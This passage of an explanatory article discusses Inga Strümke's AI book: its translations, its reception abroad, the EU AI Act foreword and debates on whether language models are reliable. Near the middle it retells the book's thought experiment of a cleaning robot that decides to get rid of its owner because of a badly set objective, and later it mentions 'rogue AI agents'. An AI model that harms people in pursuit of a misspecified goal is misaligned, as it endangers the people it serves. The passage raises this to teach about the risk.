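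Ruud concedes much of this. He discusses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and the model then writes an answer based on them. He writes that the search can find the wrong document, the data can be poor, and the model can misread them. But he disputes the conclusion that nobody can build stable systems this way. He fears that Norwegian managers will believe language models give more or less random answers, and will hesitate just when they should start getting some benefit from AI.

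Strümke does not take that further step in the sentence he quotes, or in an older remark he cites from VG, that ChatGPT is "a language model, not an information model". If she said something stronger on stage, the charge of exaggeration may be fair, but in the words he quotes she only warns against blind trust. His remedies are also close to what she wrote in her book. He wants critical data to come from known sources, important actions to follow fixed rules, and a person to make the final decision when the stakes are high. Strümke had likewise called rule-based systems safe and held people responsible for what computers decide.

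She does not dismiss what the technology can do, either. A month before the debate, *Inga Strümke: – KI-agentene er langt bedre enn de fleste masterstudentene* (Trong-Johansen, 2026) reported her view that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are far better than most master's students. Someone can be impressed by these systems and still want a person to check their work, for example whether they looked up the right Hansen.

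Lervik's approach is probably good enough for finding a customer's balance. It helps much less when the company's data contain no ready answer, such as when a manager asks which customers are likely to stop paying next year. Even if the system fetches every invoice correctly, its answer will still be an estimate.

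## Into which languages was it translated, and how was it received abroad?

Strümke's book has appeared in at least four other languages (Swedish, German, Japanese and English) and probably in Danish too. Swedish reviewers praised it as warmly as Norwegian ones did. Most of the evidence about its reception in Germany and the English-speaking countries comes from the publisher, Rheinwerk, and a handful of readers.

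| Language | Title | Publisher | Translator | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | *Maskiner som tänker* | – | – | 2023 |
| Danish | – | – | – | Probably by 2024 |
| German | *Künstliche Intelligenz: Wie sie funktioniert und was sie für uns bedeutet* | Rheinwerk | Christel Hildebrandt | 3 September 2024 |
| Japanese | *考える機械たち* ("Thinking Machines") | Seibundo Shinkosha | Yukari Hane | 11 June 2025 |
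| English | *Machines That Think: How Artificial Intelligence Works and What It Means for Us* | Rheinwerk | Lena Vatne Bjørlo | 28 January 2026 |

Strümke writes in one sentence of her preface to the German edition that the book came out in Sweden and Denmark and even made it to Japan. She gives no title, publisher or translator for the Danish edition. Seibundo Shinkosha in Tokyo did not release the Japanese edition until nine months after the German one, so presumably she knew that a Japanese publisher had bought the rights. Her wording about Denmark is firmer, so a Danish edition probably did appear, but Danish critics do not seem to have reviewed it.

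There is no sign of translations into other languages. The rights sold to eight countries, mentioned on NORLA's page on the 2023 prizes, were for a children's book.

### What the German edition added

Strümke grew up with German as a mother tongue but doubts that she could write a book in it, so Hildebrandt translated the text. Benjamin Kille of NTNU advised on technical matters. The German edition has 273 pages and cost 24.90 euros new, according to dealers' listings on AbeBooks.

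Besides Strümke's preface, the German edition has a foreword that mostly introduces the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when the Norwegian edition came out. Dalen explains that the EU chose to regulate what people use AI for rather than the technology itself. The Act sorts uses into four levels of risk. Most uses carry little or medium risk and face few requirements. A program that reads CVs and recommends applicants is high-risk, so its users must meet a series of requirements. Manipulative AI is illegal. Under separate rules, companies that make large models, such as OpenAI, must respect EU copyright, disclose what data they trained on and keep their technical documentation up to date.

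Strümke had argued for regulation in the book, and she followed the European Parliament's vote closely. A few minutes after noon on 13 March 2024, she texted Dalen to ask whether it was over. When he told her the law had passed, she replied "Wtf" and said that a bit more ceremony would have been nice.

Dalen gets the details of his main example wrong. He writes that Norway held a parliamentary election in November 2022, and that many first-time voters asked Snapchat's new chatbot, My AI, which party to choose. Norway had no election that month, and Snapchat did not launch My AI until 2023. He was probably thinking of the local elections of September 2023. His claim that the Act makes this a high-risk use is also debatable, because the rule on elections covers systems *intended* to influence how people vote, and Snapchat built My AI for general conversation.

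The foreword also gives companies a reason to buy the book. Dalen points out that organisations working with AI must teach their employees what it is and what risks it carries, and a readable introduction is an obvious thing to give them. He also promises managers that technical standards will make the Act cheaper and quicker to follow than the EU's data protection rules. He may be right, but IBM has a commercial interest in reassuring these companies because it sells AI to companies like them.

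### Was it an "instant bestseller" in Germany?

Rheinwerk made this claim in its Newswire press release for the English edition, without naming a list, rank or number of copies. Publishers usually advertise a place on the best-known German bestseller list, that of the magazine *Der Spiegel*, on the cover. Rheinwerk's German sales text for *Künstliche Intelligenz* still presents the book as a Norwegian bestseller that struck a nerve all over Scandinavia. Rheinwerk presumably wrote that text before publication, but would have had good reason to change it if the book had become a hit in Germany.

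The publicity for the English edition is stronger evidence. On NetGalley, a site where publishers offer free advance copies to reviewers, Rheinwerk presented seven quotations as excerpts from reviews of the Norwegian and German editions, but six are by Norwegian critics and the seventh is from Dalen's foreword. If a large German newspaper had praised the book, Rheinwerk would surely have quoted it.

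The sales totals from Strümke and Rheinwerk also allow for at most about 15,000 copies in Germany, and probably far fewer. Even 5,000 might be a good result for a publisher of programming manuals and enough to lead an online shop's computing category for a while, which may be all Rheinwerk meant.

### Readers in Sweden and Japan

The Swedish bookshop chain Akademibokhandeln quotes four favourable Swedish verdicts in its sales text for *Maskiner som tänker*. Litteraturmagazinet, a books magazine, gave it five out of five and called Strümke a good teacher. The women's magazine Femina joked that an AI could not have done it better. PRO Pensionären, a magazine for pensioners, found the book important and instructive.

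The most useful review is from Bibliotekstjänst, a company that reviews new books to help Swedish librarians decide what to buy. Its reviewer thought the book was among the best of its kind on the market, reliable and very well balanced between opportunities and risks, and also noted the relaxed, personal and colourful writing. Strümke had wondered whether her tone would carry over into other languages. She wrote in the German preface that readers can almost hear her talking and joking, "at least in the original version". Her tone evidently survived in Swedish, the easiest case because Swedish is so close to Norwegian.

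The Japanese edition, *考える機械たち* (Strümke, 2025), is 379 pages long, with Satoshi Kobayashi as expert supervisor. Its subtitle lists history, mechanisms and ethics, and ends with the question of whether AI will have a will of its own, which has no counterpart in the Norwegian subtitle. The publisher, Seibundo Shinkosha, obtained a recommendation from Yutaka Matsuo, a well-known AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Its online shop describes the book in English as "a science fiction book from Norway", presumably a mistranslation of "popular science".

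The same sales text includes some of the book's better examples, such as a very intelligent cleaning robot that Strümke uses to explain the loss function, the number that a system tries to make as small as possible during training. If the designers count only dirt, the robot may one day work out that its owner is the source and that the best solution is to get rid of the owner. This example is in the first part of the book, so Strümke discusses dangerous machines before the pages on superintelligence in her final chapter.

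Another is a pizza chain's digital billboard near Oslo Central Station, which showed pictures of food while a hidden camera monitored viewers' expressions. Strümke compares it with Tesla's cars, which also film their surroundings, to argue that people should judge data collection separately from its purpose. The AI Act takes a similar approach. Dalen lists emotion recognition among the banned uses, but the final law bans it only at work and in education, with some exceptions. A billboard that tried to read customers' feelings would probably count as high-risk instead.

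### Was the English text brought up to date?

Bjørlo translated the book directly from Norwegian, according to SAP Press's product page. SAP Press's description for booksellers adds that she is a senior analyst at the consultancy Oxford Research and has a doctorate from NTNU in algorithmic marketing and AI ethics. Rheinwerk therefore had a translator who knew the subject, whereas the German and Japanese editions paired a translator with a technical adviser. The subtitle, however, was translated from the German one.

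Rheinwerk doesn't advertise the English edition as revised, and judging by the table of contents from SAP Press, Strümke seems to have changed little. The eight chapters fill about 234 pages, against about 240 in German. The chapter on work, ethics and law has 30 pages in both editions, and the sections on general intelligence, superintelligence and mesa-optimization have 14 in both. Small additions might not show in the page counts, since English text usually runs shorter than German. One section heading mentions the AI Act, but the EU had published a draft of that law in 2021, so Strümke could have written about it in the original. The section on ChatGPT and worried teachers of Norwegian is now about "Concerned Teachers" in general, which adapts it for foreign readers rather than updating it.

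The English edition has a foreword and a preface, like the German edition. The foreword is probably Dalen's, because Rheinwerk uses a line from it in its English publicity.

The German translation came out 17 months after the Norwegian original, the Japanese after 26 months and the English after 33. The delay matters little for the first three chapters, which make up a third of the book and cover history, methods and data. The story of an eighteenth-century chess hoax has not dated, and the explanation of why a language model predicts the next piece of text still holds. But Strümke's claim that most AI systems in use follow hand-written rules was easier to defend in 2023, and a section about ChatGPT from that spring describes a much weaker product than the one readers of the newer translations use.

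In Trong-Johansen's interview for the technology news site Digi on 18 July 2026, Strümke said that AI agents were far better than most master's students. She supervises master's students, so she is in a good position to compare, though this was her impression and not the result of a test. Three and a half years earlier, when she was finishing the book, the worry was that schoolchildren would hand in essays written by ChatGPT.

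The English edition's headings refer to agents only in the philosophical sense of beings responsible for what they do. Readers who bought the book in January 2026 to understand that month's AI news would have found the foundations, but little about the systems in the news. A new chapter, or even a ten-page afterword, would have helped.

### The first English readers

Professional critics in Britain and the United States seem to have taken little notice of *Machines That Think*. On NetGalley, four members rated it and two wrote comments, both recommending it. One gave it five stars for explaining what AI can do "instead of making me fear for my life and job". The other, a complete novice, gave it 3.75, rounded up to four. This reader liked the history and thought the ethical questions were the highlight, but wanted more varied examples and got "a little lost" in the technical parts. Two comments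 are too few to generalise from, but the second is among the few specific criticisms of the book, and it concerns the quality that Norwegian critics praised most.

Strümke's interview with ASUG, whose members use software from the German firm SAP, accompanied a 15 per cent discount on the book and was partly an advertisement. Her answers are still substantial, and they bring the book somewhat up to date. She called the behaviour of "rogue AI agents" disconcerting and rather embarrassing for the companies behind them. The biggest misconception, she said, is that current systems have a stable, unified understanding of the world. Because language models speak so well, she argued, people credit them with beliefs and desires, then trust their answers too much and put too little into checking them. Her view is close to Tessem's complaint about thinking machines and fits poorly with the Japanese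 subtitle.

She also had "bad news" for organisations that want to remove bias from their data. Every dataset is a limited sample from a society with a history, and every goal programmers set involves a judgement about which errors matter more. She advised companies to write down their choices and defend them as policy instead of claiming the model is objective.

ASUG then asked about an example from the book, a model that mistook a husky for a wolf because most of its wolf photographs had snow in the background. Strümke replied that organisations cannot achieve safety through testing, and pointed to what the book calls the curse of dimensionality: the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, and twenty give a hundred billion billion, while a photograph can have millions of pixels.

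Nobody can test all of that, but "literally impossible" goes a little too far. If a system passes 3,000 test cases picked at random from the situations it will meet, its error rate is very probably below one in a thousand. That estimate may no longer hold if those situations change. If the test photographs also show wolves in snow and huskies on grass, the model will pass the test but fail when it meets a husky in snow. Explainable AI, Strümke's own field, can help because it lets researchers see that the model is relying on the snow before it makes that mistake.

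### A general book from a computing press

In Norway, the general publisher Kagge sold *Maskiner som tenker* through ordinary bookshops. Rheinwerk's American branch, by contrast, sells manuals. SAP Press recommends two other titles to people who look at *Machines That Think*, a guide to PyTorch (a toolkit for programming neural networks) and a 910-page Excel handbook. The German bookseller Preigu files the English edition under programming languages. Rheinwerk's German shop offers a discount to members of DSAG, the German-speaking SAP users' group, and the American branch offers a similar one to members of ASUG, the American group.

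This probably narrowed the book's audience. Dealers in the United States, Britain and Australia list new copies on AbeBooks, but a reader with no technical background has to hear about the book first, usually from a newspaper, a bookshop table or a friend. A large trade publisher has publicists who pitch books to review editors and bookshop buyers. Rheinwerk has better contacts among people who use computers at work, and they may well buy the book for colleagues who need an introduction to AI. Strümke told ASUG that readers had recommended it both for their company's board and for their grandmother, but Rheinwerk can reach company boards far more easily than general readers.

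The comparison with a trade publisher may also be unfair to Rheinwerk. English-language publishers translate few books, and by 2026 they had plenty of introductions to AI by authors who write in English. Without Rheinwerk, which already had the German edition and an American office, there might have been no English edition.
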